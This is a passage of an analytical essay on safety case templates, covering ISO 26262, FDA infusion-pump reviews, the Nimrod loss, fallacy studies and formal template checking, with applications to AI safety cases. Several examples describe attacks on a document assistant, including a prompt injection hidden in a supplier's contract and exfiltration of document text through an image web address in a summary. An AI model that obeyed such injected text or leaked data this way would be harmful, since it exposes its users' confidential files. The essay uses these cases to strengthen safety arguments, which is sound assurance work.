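Chowdhury's doctoral thesis, *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), supervised by Wassyng, shows how to build a template from an existing standard. It sets out ten principles and applies them to ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars.

The first principle is to model the standard, using diagrams of its processes, definitions and required documents. The second is to model how products differ. For adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, this means charting which features every version has, which only some have, and which exclude each other. The third, which Chowdhury calls "flip-it", turns the standard's sequence of steps into a branch of claims and sub-claims. The fourth is that when a clause contains several requirements, the claim above them holds only if the product meets them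 all. The other six deal with optional branches, evidence and completeness.

Applied to a driver-assistance system, these principles produce a top claim supported by six others. Five follow ISO 26262 and cover the requirements, the implementation, production and maintenance, and the management of configurations and changes. The sixth is that drivers and engineers operate the system within its designers' assumptions. Chowdhury added it because the standard lacks it and the system could become unsafe if someone violated an assumption. The template therefore includes a claim that engineers could easily have missed if they had worked through the standard clause by clause.

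The template from the same project soon needed more work from an expert. ISO 26262 is about safety, so the first version didn't cover hacking. Chowdhury extended it with SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles, and then again for updates that manufacturers send to cars remotely. Remote updates give hackers a new way to attack a car, and no technician is present to check the installation. In one incident, an update to an entertainment system made the display in front of the driver restart repeatedly with bright purple flashes. The extended template helped Chowdhury identify possible vulnerabilities in remote updates, but he was an assurance researcher who had built the original. A car maker's staff would have needed to notice that the old template was no longer enough.

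Chowdhury also proposes twelve criteria for judging a finished case. Five concern its structure: syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. The other seven concern its content: whether the case has a convincing basis, how rigorous the argument is, how good the hazard analysis is, whether the author argues for completeness, how the author handles repeated arguments, whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and how much confidence the case deserves. He gives separate procedures for developers and external reviewers. Someone with little training could probably check the syntax and use the rest of the list to see where to look, but the list wouldn't make them a good judge of rigour. Chowdhury says that evaluation can't be fully objective, and he expects external reviewers to use their expertise and experience.

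### The experience with infusion pumps

The experience of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some indication of how assurance cases work for a single product type. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the FDA turned to assurance cases to improve manufacturers' submissions because it was dissatisfied with how often manufacturers recalled products that had passed reviews based mainly on process.

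Chowdhury lists recommendations that the FDA made after reviewing safety cases for infusion pumps. Manufacturers should:

- argue separately that their hazard analysis is complete, and include its methods and results
- use argument structures suited to particular subjects, such as software, human factors and reliability
- justify the criteria by which they accept a safety control
- trace every hazardous situation they have identified through the case
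- add an executive summary if they use a notation of their own.

The FDA also offers feedback before a formal submission, and uses data from products already on the market to check the safety argument. Since these recommendations came from reviewing real cases, they probably reflect what reviewers found missing or hard to follow. Several concern reasoning, such as completeness and justifying criteria, which engineers don't automatically learn from knowing how a pump works.

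Manufacturers keep most assurance cases confidential, so outsiders can say little about their quality. Wassyng and colleagues had seen some industrial cases but couldn't quote them, and they don't say how many were for pumps. They thought cases had improved over about five years. In earlier years they had seen one whose top claim amounted to "we followed an accepted process". But manufacturers still tended to write the case late and regard it as a necessary evil, and it was often unclear why a piece of evidence supported a claim.

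Wassyng and colleagues don't report whether recalls of infusion pumps fell, so their account can't show that assurance cases made the pumps safer. It doesn't test templates either. Chowdhury says manufacturers still structured their cases differently for products of the same family, which makes the cases hard for a regulator to evaluate. The infusion-pump experience therefore supports the complaint behind the McMaster proposal more than the proposed remedy.

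### A library of parts for AI

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, want templates to make AI safety cases less subjective and more consistent. They offer a library of parts that a team can combine, instead of one complete argument for each type of product.

The library has three types of claim. An assertion-based claim is that the system is safe, or at least as safe as a comparator. A constrained claim is that it is safe within stated limits, for instance when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. A capability-based claim is that the system can't do the harm, either because of an outside control, such as having no internet connection, or because of something in the model itself, such as trained refusals. Separating outside controls from the model's own behaviour helps a beginner because they need different evidence. The developer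 can inspect a filter that blocks harmful answers, but if the model itself refuses, the developer has to find out whether people can persuade it to answer.

Lee and colleagues group arguments by the reason they give for believing the claim:

- Demonstrative arguments show that several layers of protection together meet the safety criteria.
- Comparative arguments show that the system does no worse than a baseline.
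- Risk-based arguments show that the estimated risk is below a limit, or that the developer follows a risk-management framework.
- Causal arguments explain why something went wrong and how the developer removed the cause.
- Capability-oriented arguments show that controls or the model's own limits prevent the harm.
- Normative arguments rely on conformity with recognised standards.

There are seven categories of evidence: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, mathematical models of risk, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings. Four patterns combine claims, arguments and evidence for situations that often arise with AI.

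| Pattern | Situation | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find new abilities and hazards during testing | The system is safe for certain tasks under certain controls | The controls work, the developer has explained and fixed the hazards it found, and the remaining risk is below a limit |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There is no correct answer to score against | The system is at least as safe as a comparator | Tests of consistency and capability, interactive exercises, and a reason for choosing the comparator |
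| Continuous evolution | The model, its data or its tools keep changing | The system is still acceptably safe after an update | Controls on changes, a comparison with the previous version, and live indicators within set bounds |
| Threshold comparator | Several limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the relevant limits | A rule, declared in advance, for combining the results, and a reason for the order of priority |

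The marginal-risk pattern has a simple mathematical core. If *R* is a measure of risk, the difference between the new system and the comparator is

Δ = R_new − R_comparator

and the author has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that Δ is no greater than a margin δ. Lee and colleagues demonstrate the pattern on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

Template users must also declare the comparator and thresholds if the argument has any, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the changes that will trigger a new assessment. Lee and colleagues chose these three fields because published AI safety cases often omitted them or left them vague. For the document assistant in the first section, a team might name staff-written summaries as the comparator and set a limit of 2% for seriously misleading summaries. The evidence would have to come from reviewers outside the development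 team and include long contracts. A new model version, tool or type of document would trigger a new assessment. These entries would have exposed the mismatch between the short test documents and the long contracts, but only if someone on the team knew to mention contracts.

A team that uses the CSIRO library has to fill in the template fields itself, which means setting its own margin, picking its own comparator and deciding what counts as good evidence. Under the McMaster proposal, by contrast, experts would set the acceptance criteria for everyone. The CSIRO library helps a team with the form of its argument, but much less with deciding what is safe enough.

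Some of the reasoning printed in the templates also needs an expert to assess it. The continuous-evolution pattern suggests showing that an update caused "no statistically significant degradation". Suppose the old version fails 4 of 200 tests and the new one fails 8. The failure rate has doubled, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the update passes. A small test makes this outcome more likely, which gives the developer an incentive to test less. The author should set a margin, as in the marginal-risk pattern, and show that any decline is unlikely to exceed it. Even then, small declines could add up over successive updates unless the author also compares each version with a fixed baseline.

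Another example in the library is an argument from two premises, that the system follows the developer's safety framework and that no system following it poses unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but the second premise contains nearly all of the safety argument. A non-specialist could fill in the name of the company's framework and produce something close to the "accepted process" claim that Wassyng and colleagues criticised.

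### When the system is one the experts didn't foresee

The argument for letting developers write safety cases depends on the experts' reasoning in the template still being right for the developer's system. According to Chowdhury, a template built from a standard supplies most of the argument for compliance as long as the people who wrote it foresaw how the product would vary. For example, a template for insulin pumps has a branch for pumps with a light, but it may have no blank for a feature that nobody anticipated, and nothing to alert the developer to the gap.

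The McMaster group responds by keeping the product type narrow. People who write a template for insulin pumps can study the connectors and meters that manufacturers use, and a new pump will probably resemble the old ones. If experts do miss something, they can correct the shared template once and tell every developer. This is a reasonable reply for pumps, but Wassyng and colleagues call their results for infusion pumps preliminary and say they have no proof yet that a single structure can cover a product type without too many differences.

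Templates are much harder to use for general-purpose AI. Lee and colleagues say that developers can't list all of a system's hazards before it operates. The same model can behave differently with another prompt, document source or set of tools. Even the McMaster group's stable top level fits poorly. Two of its four claims are that the requirements are correct and that the device meets them, but nobody writes a full specification of a general-purpose model's behaviour before training it.

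An AI agent that uses other companies' software resembles what Wassyng and colleagues call an open system, one built by combining existing systems. They say that their templates can't adequately handle open systems and that they don't yet know how to extend the templates to do so.

Supporters of this view can reply that a template could cover just one use, such as summarising documents, or one kind of harm, as the cyber inability template does, rather than everything a model can do. The products it covered would then differ much less, but they could still fail in ways the template's writers didn't expect. In a prompt injection, for example, text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. Experts who wrote a template for document assistants before anyone knew of this problem could have left it out, and every developer who filled in the template correctly would have repeated the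 omission.

The model may also change while its use stays the same. The CSIRO library deals with this through update triggers, but a trigger doesn't help when a supplier changes its model without telling anyone. A developer could reduce this risk by staying on one version of the model, repeating a set of tests on a schedule, removing the system's tools and limiting it to one task. These steps would make an AI product more like an insulin pump and make a template written by experts more reliable, but the resulting safety case would cover only that restricted product, not the general-purpose model inside it.

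## The view that safety arguments need trained authors

If the experts who write a template overlook a way for a system to fail, the person filling in the template has to notice it. People who think safety arguments need trained authors regard this as the hardest part of the work and doubt that a template can do it for anyone. According to Rushby, it is hard because an author would in principle have to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. There may be infinitely many of both, and the author has limited time and money, so every safety case leaves things out and someone has to judge which omissions matter.

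A form may make people less likely to make this judgement, because they concentrate on the blanks and feel they have finished once they have filled them all. A template that looks thorough may even make the problem worse, because its users have less reason to wonder what else belongs in it.

How the task is put to the author also matters. Suppose an engineer has to support the claim, from the miniature safety case in the first section, that the document assistant can't send a document outside the company. She lists the assistant's tools, confirms that none of them can send email or upload files, and attaches the list as evidence. Someone trying to refute the claim would ask how a document could get out without those tools. The assistant might put an image in its summary whose web address points to an outsider's server and contains part of the document. When the reader's browser loads the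 image, it sends that text to the server. The engineer may know about this trick but not have thought of it, because she was looking for reasons to believe the claim. Training in assurance would have prompted her to ask the question, but answering it takes knowledge of the system.

A large safety case also needs somebody to keep its parts consistent. Rushby thinks it is impractical for one person to write and manage all of it, so several people have to share the work, and anyone who relies on a claim must understand it the same way as the person who wrote it. For example, a security team might show that "the assistant" leaks nothing, meaning the version without web search, and a product team might then use that claim for the version with web search. The combined argument would be wrong even though each team did its own part correctly. GSN lets authors refer to claims in another part of the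 case, but when Rushby wrote in 2015, no tool checked that the assumptions matched. A trained author could therefore be useful even where engineers write most of the text.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger years before anyone wrote a safety case for the aircraft.

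The defence contractor BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of that safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, another contractor, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

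BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that it hadn't finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could be both, so these percentages can't be added. The fire hazard from the duct, listed in the safety case as H73, was one of these. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained.

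The other two organisations could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it didn't read the reports carefully. The team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

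Haddon-Cave attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the safety case was virtually worthless as a safety tool and gave a false sense of security. Haddon-Cave believed that proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

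The Nimrod case is good evidence against routine form-filling, but it doesn't show that training prevents it. Professionals produced this safety case. Haddon-Cave criticised BAE's Chief Airworthiness Engineer, the ministry team's Safety Manager and QinetiQ's Technical Assurance Manager, among others. It isn't clear from their titles whether they had studied how to write safety arguments, but no one needs special training to see that a safety case with 40% of its hazards open is unfinished. The people responsible needed to read the reports, have enough time to do the work properly, and be honest about what they hadn't done.

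A template might have helped with part of this if it had included a rule against claiming the aircraft was safe while any hazard remained open. BAE Systems would then have had to finish the work or lie more directly. But the rule wouldn't have caught H73 once the ministry's team had rated it "Tolerable", because the form would then have been complete. Someone still had to know enough about the duct and the fuel system to see that the rating was wrong.

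### Whether writing a safety case encourages bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the task of showing that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. People tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and to interpret what they find as support for that conclusion. Leveson wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

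If Leveson is right, the problem affects trained authors as well as beginners. An expert who wants to reach a particular conclusion may even be better at finding support for it. Her argument therefore supports training authors only if the training makes them challenge their own conclusions, and it equally supports having someone else challenge those conclusions.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that Leveson usefully reminds readers of the limitations of safety cases but denies that she shows they don't work. Wilkinson adds that proving this may not have been her aim, and objects that she devotes much more space to Nimrod than to researchers who have described the benefits of safety cases. The objection is fair, because one badly managed project can't show what usually happens. Wilkinson also concedes that there is no rigorous body of evidence on whether safety cases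 work. Sujan (2016), writing about healthcare, cites Leveson for a similar point about regulators' use of safety cases.

Rushby takes confirmation bias as seriously as Leveson does. He sees two main problems in evaluating an assurance case. Evaluators must work out how far doubts about some parts should reduce confidence in the whole, and human judgement is fallible, above all because of confirmation bias. He still supports assurance cases, and his study of the aviation guidelines DO-178C gives a reason to write the argument down even if its author is biased.

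Rushby tried to reconstruct the unstated argument behind the section of DO-178C on reviewing high-level software requirements. He suggests that the reviews are meant to establish that these requirements correctly represent what the larger system needs. This follows if the requirements include everything the system needs, state it correctly and add nothing extra. He found objectives that matched these points and five others whose purpose was less obvious. He interprets some of these five as ways to increase confidence in the main argument. For example, if engineers can verify each requirement, they are more likely to have checked it properly against the system's needs. A developer could meet every objective in the section without knowing which ones the conclusion depends on.

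Getting rid of safety cases would therefore leave engineers relying on unwritten arguments, which are hard to criticise. This is a good answer to anyone who takes Leveson's point as a reason to return to checklists, but it doesn't solve the problem she describes, because somebody still has to want to criticise the written argument. Developers can assign this to an independent reviewer, but then the safety case depends on the reviewer having the skill that its author lacks.

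### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Nimrod is only one safety case. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies in three other industrial safety arguments. From the eight publicly available arguments they had found, they chose three that someone without expert knowledge of the field could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

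| Safety case | What the researchers read | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

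The combined list counts a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. For the waste store, the reviewers later decided that one of the three passages A had marked was valid.

The most common error in the first safety case was to offer evidence that didn't support the claim directly above it. For example, four statements were meant to support the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one was about validity. The other three established that the people in charge had specified various aspects of the training, and even a badly designed course can be completely specified. An author who treats the boxes under a claim as blanks to fill could easily make this mistake, because every box would contain a true statement on roughly the right subject.

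In the third safety case, both reviewers found arguments that inferred the safety of the whole airspace from the safety of its parts. The authors hadn't considered what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Kelly and McDermid's pattern guards against this omission by requiring the writer to address interactions between functions. A good pattern would have prompted the authors to address the handover, so this example supports templates as much as training.

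The totals make fallacies look more numerous than they were. In the first safety case, 15 of the 29 fallacies came from one inference that the authors repeated. If those count as one error, that case's total falls to 15. Greenwell and colleagues also read only the diagrams in the two airspace cases, so they may have counted some evidence as missing when it was in the surrounding text. Both airspace cases were preliminary, so their authors might have improved them later.

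The two reviewers often disagreed. The figures imply that they both marked only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case and four of the 14 in the third. Part of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But each reviewer also marked two passages in the first case as ambiguous or misleading, and they didn't choose the same ones. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A noticed a greater variety of fallacies because A had more experience of logic and argument. This comparison is the study's only evidence about training, and both reviewers were reading safety cases, not writing them.

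Greenwell and colleagues don't say what training the people who wrote the three cases had, so their study shows that published safety arguments can contain basic errors of reasoning, but not that trained authors make fewer. In an abstract for an earlier version of the work, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight nevertheless conclude that developers need to know about these fallacies when they write safety arguments.

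Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies, in eight groups, to teach safety professionals who "may lack formal training in logic or argumentation". They arranged it so that these readers could begin with the kind of argument in front of them, without learning the whole list. One entry is "arguing from ignorance", illustrated by a safety case whose author claims to have identified every credible hazard because there is no evidence of any others. The argument is acceptable only if the author also shows that a thorough search found no other hazards. Someone filling in the cyber inability template could make the same mistake with its unsupported side-claims, for example by writing that nobody knows of another reason for a low score.

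If a list like this works, it narrows the gap between the two views, because developers could learn some of what a trained author knows from a few pages of definitions and examples. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to test whether the list made reviewers more accurate. They left deliberate deception off the list because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it. That omission matters for Nimrod, since the list wouldn't help a reader whose supplier was concealing unfinished work.

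### Who should write the safety case

After describing how badly the contractors had performed, Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring its safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases". The new name would partly address Leveson's concern, because an author asked for a risk case has to start with what could go wrong.

According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave's criticisms extended beyond Nimrod to a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases. He said that they were too long, used obscure language and didn't concentrate on the major hazards, and that the ministry routinely outsourced them to consultants. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also criticised the lack of input from the people who operate the equipment, and he included "home-grown"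 among six principles for a good safety case.

This advice partly supports the view that a system's developers should write the case. A consultant who has never worked on an aircraft may know how to structure an argument and still overlook a hot duct near a fuel tank. But Nimrod also shows that writing a safety case in-house isn't enough, since the ministry's own team rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

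Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, warns that a company can't buy a safety case from consultants and leave it on a shelf for auditors, because its own staff have to carry out the measures in it and update it when operations change. He also thinks a larger operator's existing staff are unlikely to have the competence to write one, so the company has to employ suitably qualified people. For an AI developer, this would mean employing someone trained in assurance to work alongside the evaluators, with enough time to learn how the model behaves. That costs more than buying a report or handing the evaluators a template, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire.

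Professional guidance mostly describes how authors should work and is less definite about who they should be. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks that competent, authorised people or organisations compile or approve the evidence. If an author makes an assertion without evidence, its truth should be obvious to practitioners in the system's field. An assurance specialist from outside that field can't judge this alone. For a claim about how language models respond to extra training, the specialist would have to ask the people who train them.

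The group also warns about writing claims before there is evidence for them. Such claims are useful for planning, but they can become self-fulfilling prophecies if everyone then works to confirm them. To prevent this, the group wants a critical review and a programme of work broad enough to find counter-evidence. The warning applies particularly to templates, because a template consists almost entirely of such claims when a developer first adopts it. A developer that runs only the tests the template names is unlikely to discover that it needed a different test.

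Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact, and safety cases that are only paperwork. He helped write the catalogue of software patterns described earlier, but he expects the greatest improvement to come from changing how people produce safety cases rather than from new notations or tools. His method requires authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe. A template could include a blank for these, and a conscientious beginner would fill it in, but whether the entry was a serious objection or an easy one would still depend on the author.

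The British armed forces now try to teach this awareness. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, gives authors an example of a structured argument and a checklist for describing how an aircraft will operate. It pairs these with a chapter on common pitfalls, which draws on the Nimrod safety case, Haddon-Cave's more general criticisms and an article by Tim Kelly.

AI developers have less guidance of this kind, but the AI Security Institute mentioned training when it introduced its cyber inability template. It said that a full safety case would also include arguments about the organisation and its people, such as that it has an appropriate safety culture or that "relevant staff have appropriate knowledge and training". The institute didn't specify whether these staff include the people who write the safety case. If they do, a developer that gives the template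 to untrained engineers would have to argue in the safety case that the engineers were competent to fill it in.

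## The view that a template is safe to use only when its conditions are checked

People who hold the third view treat a safety case template as a rule of inference, which lets someone draw a conclusion from certain claims whenever certain conditions hold. Experts work out the rule once and show that it is sound. They think an untrained person can then use it, provided that the conditions are written down and that somebody else, or a piece of software, checks them. Similarly, a carpenter who can't prove Pythagoras's theorem can still use it to find the right length for a diagonal brace, as long as the corner is square, which can be checked with a set square.

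On this view, a template with unstated conditions is unsafe for non-specialists even if experts wrote it, because the user can't tell when it stops applying. The view also answers part of the argument for trained authors. Suppose a template let people infer the safety of an airspace from its parts only if handovers between regions are safe. Someone filling it in would have to supply evidence about handovers or leave the condition visibly unmet, even if they didn't recognise the fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found.

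This view depends on people being able to judge an argument's reasoning separately from its subject matter, a principle of logic that Rushby defends. Anyone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, can conclude B whatever A and B are about. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument influenced some pioneers of assurance cases, gave up this separation because he was studying fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence. He accepts that classical logic may need adjusting for safety arguments but doesn't want to abandon it. If nobody could judge the reasoning separately, an expert in the subject would have to assess every inference in every new safety case, and a template would save much less work.

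### Building an argument from a table

Denney and Pai, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, define patterns precisely enough for software to fill them in. Each parameter has a type, which limits what a user can enter. For example, a user entering the severity of an accident might have to choose among "catastrophic", "hazardous", "major", "minor" and "no safety effect". The software would reject "serious" because it isn't on the list, but it would accept "minor" even for a hazard that could destroy the aircraft.

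The user puts the entries in a table. The table below is invented, but it follows a simplified version of Denney and Pai's pattern for safety requirements.

| Attach to | Requirement | Lower-level requirements | Method of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (top) | R1: The assistant can't send a document outside the company | R1.1: None of its tools can send email or upload files. R1.2: Its summaries can't load images from outside addresses | | |
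| R1.1 | | | Inspection of the tools | Report A |
| R1.2 | | | Test of the summary display | Report B |

The software uses this table to build an argument that R1 holds because R1.1 and R1.2 hold. It supports R1.1 and R1.2 with a method and a report each. The first column determines where each row goes in the argument. The software also adds the fixed wording, such as the statement in one box that the argument goes through the lower-level requirements one by one.

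A diagram can serve as a pattern only if every repeated branch leads to a blank that the table fills, because otherwise the software couldn't work out how many copies to make. Every loop must also have a way out, and no box in the finished argument may have two parents. The table's entries must have the right types, each branch must have a permitted number of entries, and an entry low in the argument needs entries above it, up to the point where its row attaches. Denney and Pai sketch a proof that when all these conditions hold, the software produces a correctly formed argument or the upper part of one. The argument is complete if the table also contains everything the pattern requires lower down.

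"Correctly formed" here means only that the argument starts with a claim, evidence attaches to claims, and a strategy comes between a claim and its sub-claims. The last rule forbids the direct link between goals that Rushby complained about in GSN, but a strategy box can contain any text. Denney and Pai acknowledge that practitioners often break the rule, and their software also accepts a looser version of it.

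A table can also count as "complete" with an entry missing. If the user never thinks of R1.2, a table with only R1.1 can still meet every condition. The software will then produce a finished argument that the assistant can't leak documents because its tools can't send them, which is the mistake the engineer made in the previous section.

Software can detect when a user enters R1.2 but no test for it. Denney and Pai's program makes this error harder to see because it leaves out any box that has no data, so the blank that should have held the test disappears from the diagram. They mention that a program could instead keep such boxes and mark them as unfilled, which would be safer for an untrained user.

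A separate check can catch this error. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai describe AdvoCATE, a set of programs that can test whether every claim in an argument eventually leads to evidence. They ran this test on part of a safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The argument failed, and the software listed the claims responsible.

### A template that comes with a proof

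A correctly formed argument may still be a bad one. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, address the further question of whether the conclusion follows. They define a template by the kind of claim it supports, a rule that turns the user's entries into sub-claims, and a condition called the correctness criterion. The template is valid if, for any entries *x* and any system *M*,

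C(x, M) ⇒ [(g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ P(M)]

where *C* is the condition, *g₁* to *gₙ* are the sub-claims, and *P(M)* is the top claim that the system has the property *P*. In words, whenever the condition holds, true sub-claims guarantee a true top claim. The template's writers prove this once. Its users only have to meet the condition and support the sub-claims.

Murphy and colleagues illustrate the definition with a template by Viger and colleagues for claims about everything in a set. To show that *P* holds for every member of *S*, the user chooses smaller sets *X₁* to *Xₙ* and shows that *P* holds for every member of each. The condition is that together these sets cover *S*:

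S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any member *s* of *S*. By the condition, *s* belongs to at least one of the smaller sets, *Xₖ*.
2. By the sub-claim for *Xₖ*, *P* holds for *s*. Since *s* could be any member of *S*, *P* holds for all of *S*.

The smaller sets may overlap or include things outside *S*. That may give the author more to prove, but it doesn't weaken the argument.

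Suppose a company wants to show that no attacker can make its document assistant reveal a file the attacker has no right to see. Its security team lists four classes of attacker, but the author writes sub-claims for only three.

| Class of attacker in S | Set that covers it | Sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with no contact with the system | X₁ | True |
| Employees with ordinary accounts | X₂ | True |
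| Employees who have stolen a colleague's password | X₃ | True |
| Suppliers who send documents that the assistant will summarise | None | None |

Every sub-claim is true and the evidence for each may be excellent, but the top claim is unsupported. A supplier could hide a prompt injection in a contract to make the assistant add text from other files to its summary. The top claim may still be true, since the assistant may ignore such instructions, but nobody has shown that it does. Software can compare the two lists and report that suppliers are missing. The author then has to write a fourth sub-claim or narrow the top claim, and doesn't need training in logic to see why.

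The proof covers only claims about each member of a set separately. Suppose the company's top claim were that the total chance of a leak is below 1% a year, and the author showed that each of the four classes of attacker had a 0.4% chance of causing one. Every class would be covered and each figure would be below the limit, but the total could reach 1.6%. A claim about a total needs a different template, with a condition about how the risks add up. A non-specialist could easily miss this because the two claims look alike. Software could catch the mistake only if someone had recorded which kind of claim each one was.

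### Conditions on evidence and on updates

Murphy and colleagues also give templates for evidence that comes from an analysis. One of their examples uses a model checker, a program that looks through every possible run of a model of a system. The top claim is that whenever an alarm occurs, the system later reaches a safe state. It rests on three sub-claims:

- the formula given to the checker expresses this requirement correctly
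- the checker found no violation
- a clean result from this checker means that no run violates the formula.

The condition is that the model in the top claim is the same one the checker analysed. This addresses the earlier mix-up between an assistant with web search and one without, which software could have detected if both teams had recorded the exact version of the model.

Even in this highly formal example, the checker supports only the second sub-claim, and expert opinion supports the other two. Denney and Pai have a pattern for the same step, translating a requirement from ordinary words into a formula, in which the claims that the translation is valid are optional. The user can assume it is valid instead, though Denney and Pai say this might need further justification. An untrained user who deletes everything optional would remove the claims that connect the proof to the real requirement.

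Conditions that hold today may fail after an update. Murphy and colleagues study product lines, which are families of products that share most of their software but have different features. A family with *n* optional features can have up to 2ⁿ products, so ten features can produce 1,024, too many to write a separate assurance case for each. Their method builds one case for the whole family and records which parts apply to which products. When the family changes, the method identifies the parts of the argument that may need revision. They designed it to give the same answer as checking each product separately. An AI company that sells one assistant with many optional tools has a similar problem, although its products are much harder to describe in a formal model.

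### Conditions for arguments in ordinary language

Most safety arguments contain claims that nobody can turn into formulas, so under the third view some conditions have to be stated in words. CAE blocks state them in side-claims. According to Rushby, guidance for the larger GSN patterns consists of "critical questions" for the author to consider. A side-claim states what has to be true, whereas a critical question helps a non-specialist only if they can recognise a bad answer.

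Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard later developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter method based on the CAE blocks. The author has to justify each step with a side-claim, so that the conclusion follows from the sub-claims and the side-claim together. The author also looks for defeaters at each step, records them, and either answers them or openly accepts the remaining doubt. The method offers pre-built sub-arguments for reasoning that recurs across safety cases, each with conditions for its use. An author who followed this method couldn't treat the cyber inability template's unsupported side-claims as settled.

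A sub-argument about sampling shows how this could help someone without training. Suppose a library contains the inference that if an assistant seldom misleads readers in a sample of summaries, it will seldom mislead them in general use. One of its conditions is that the evaluators drew the documents at random from those that staff will summarise. The author of the miniature safety case might never have thought of the defeater about short documents. But experts have already written the condition into the library, so anyone on the team can discover that it fails by checking how the evaluators chose the documents.

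The order of conditions can matter too. Rushby gives the example of the claim that x/y is greater than 3, which makes no sense if y is zero. He suggests interpreting each sub-claim assuming the earlier ones in the same step are true. In the miniature, the limit on misleading summaries means nothing until the company has defined "misleading", so a template should require the definition before the limit. Otherwise, a user could enter 2%, run the test, and decide afterwards which errors count.

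### What software can't establish

Software can check that a user has filled in a field, that an entry has the right type, or that one finite list covers another. It can check what an entry means only as far as someone has expressed that meaning formally. Denney and Pai place essentially no restrictions on the text inside a box. Users can attach labels, for instance to mark a claim as a response to a particular regulation, and AdvoCATE can search for these, but a wrong label will produce a wrong search result.

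In one example, the argument that a system can tolerate the failure of its lithium battery relies partly on a spare, and a box records the assumption that the spare fails independently of the main battery. Software can confirm that the box exists, but someone has to check whether the assumption is true by asking whether both batteries came from the same faulty batch, or sit so close together that one fire would destroy both.

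A small slip in Denney and Pai's paper shows how meaning can go wrong even when the form is correct. They define a measure of progress called "developedClaimRatio" as the number of *undeveloped* claims divided by the number of all claims, so a safety case that scored 90% would have only 10% of its claims developed. Their text describes the formula correctly, but a manager who saw only the name and the score would think the work was nearly finished. The formula follows the rules of the language, so the software would calculate it without reporting an error.

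Software can also trace the effects of a condition that fails. In OntoGSN, the GSN database by Momcilovic and colleagues, if someone marks an assumption as untrue, the program marks the claims that depend on it as untrue too. This errs on the side of caution, since a claim that has lost its support might still be true. Marking an assumption as true doesn't mark those claims as true, because a true assumption isn't enough to make a claim true. Somebody still has to discover that an assumption is untrue, but the tracing is then useful after an update, when one changed fact may affect dozens of claims.

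The condition in the attacker example has a similar weakness. Software could detect that the author's sets omitted suppliers only because the security team had included suppliers in *S*. If the team had forgotten them, *S* would have contained three classes, the author's three sets would have covered it, and the check would have passed. An author under pressure could get the same result by deleting suppliers from *S*. The argument would then meet its condition, but the assistant would be no safer.

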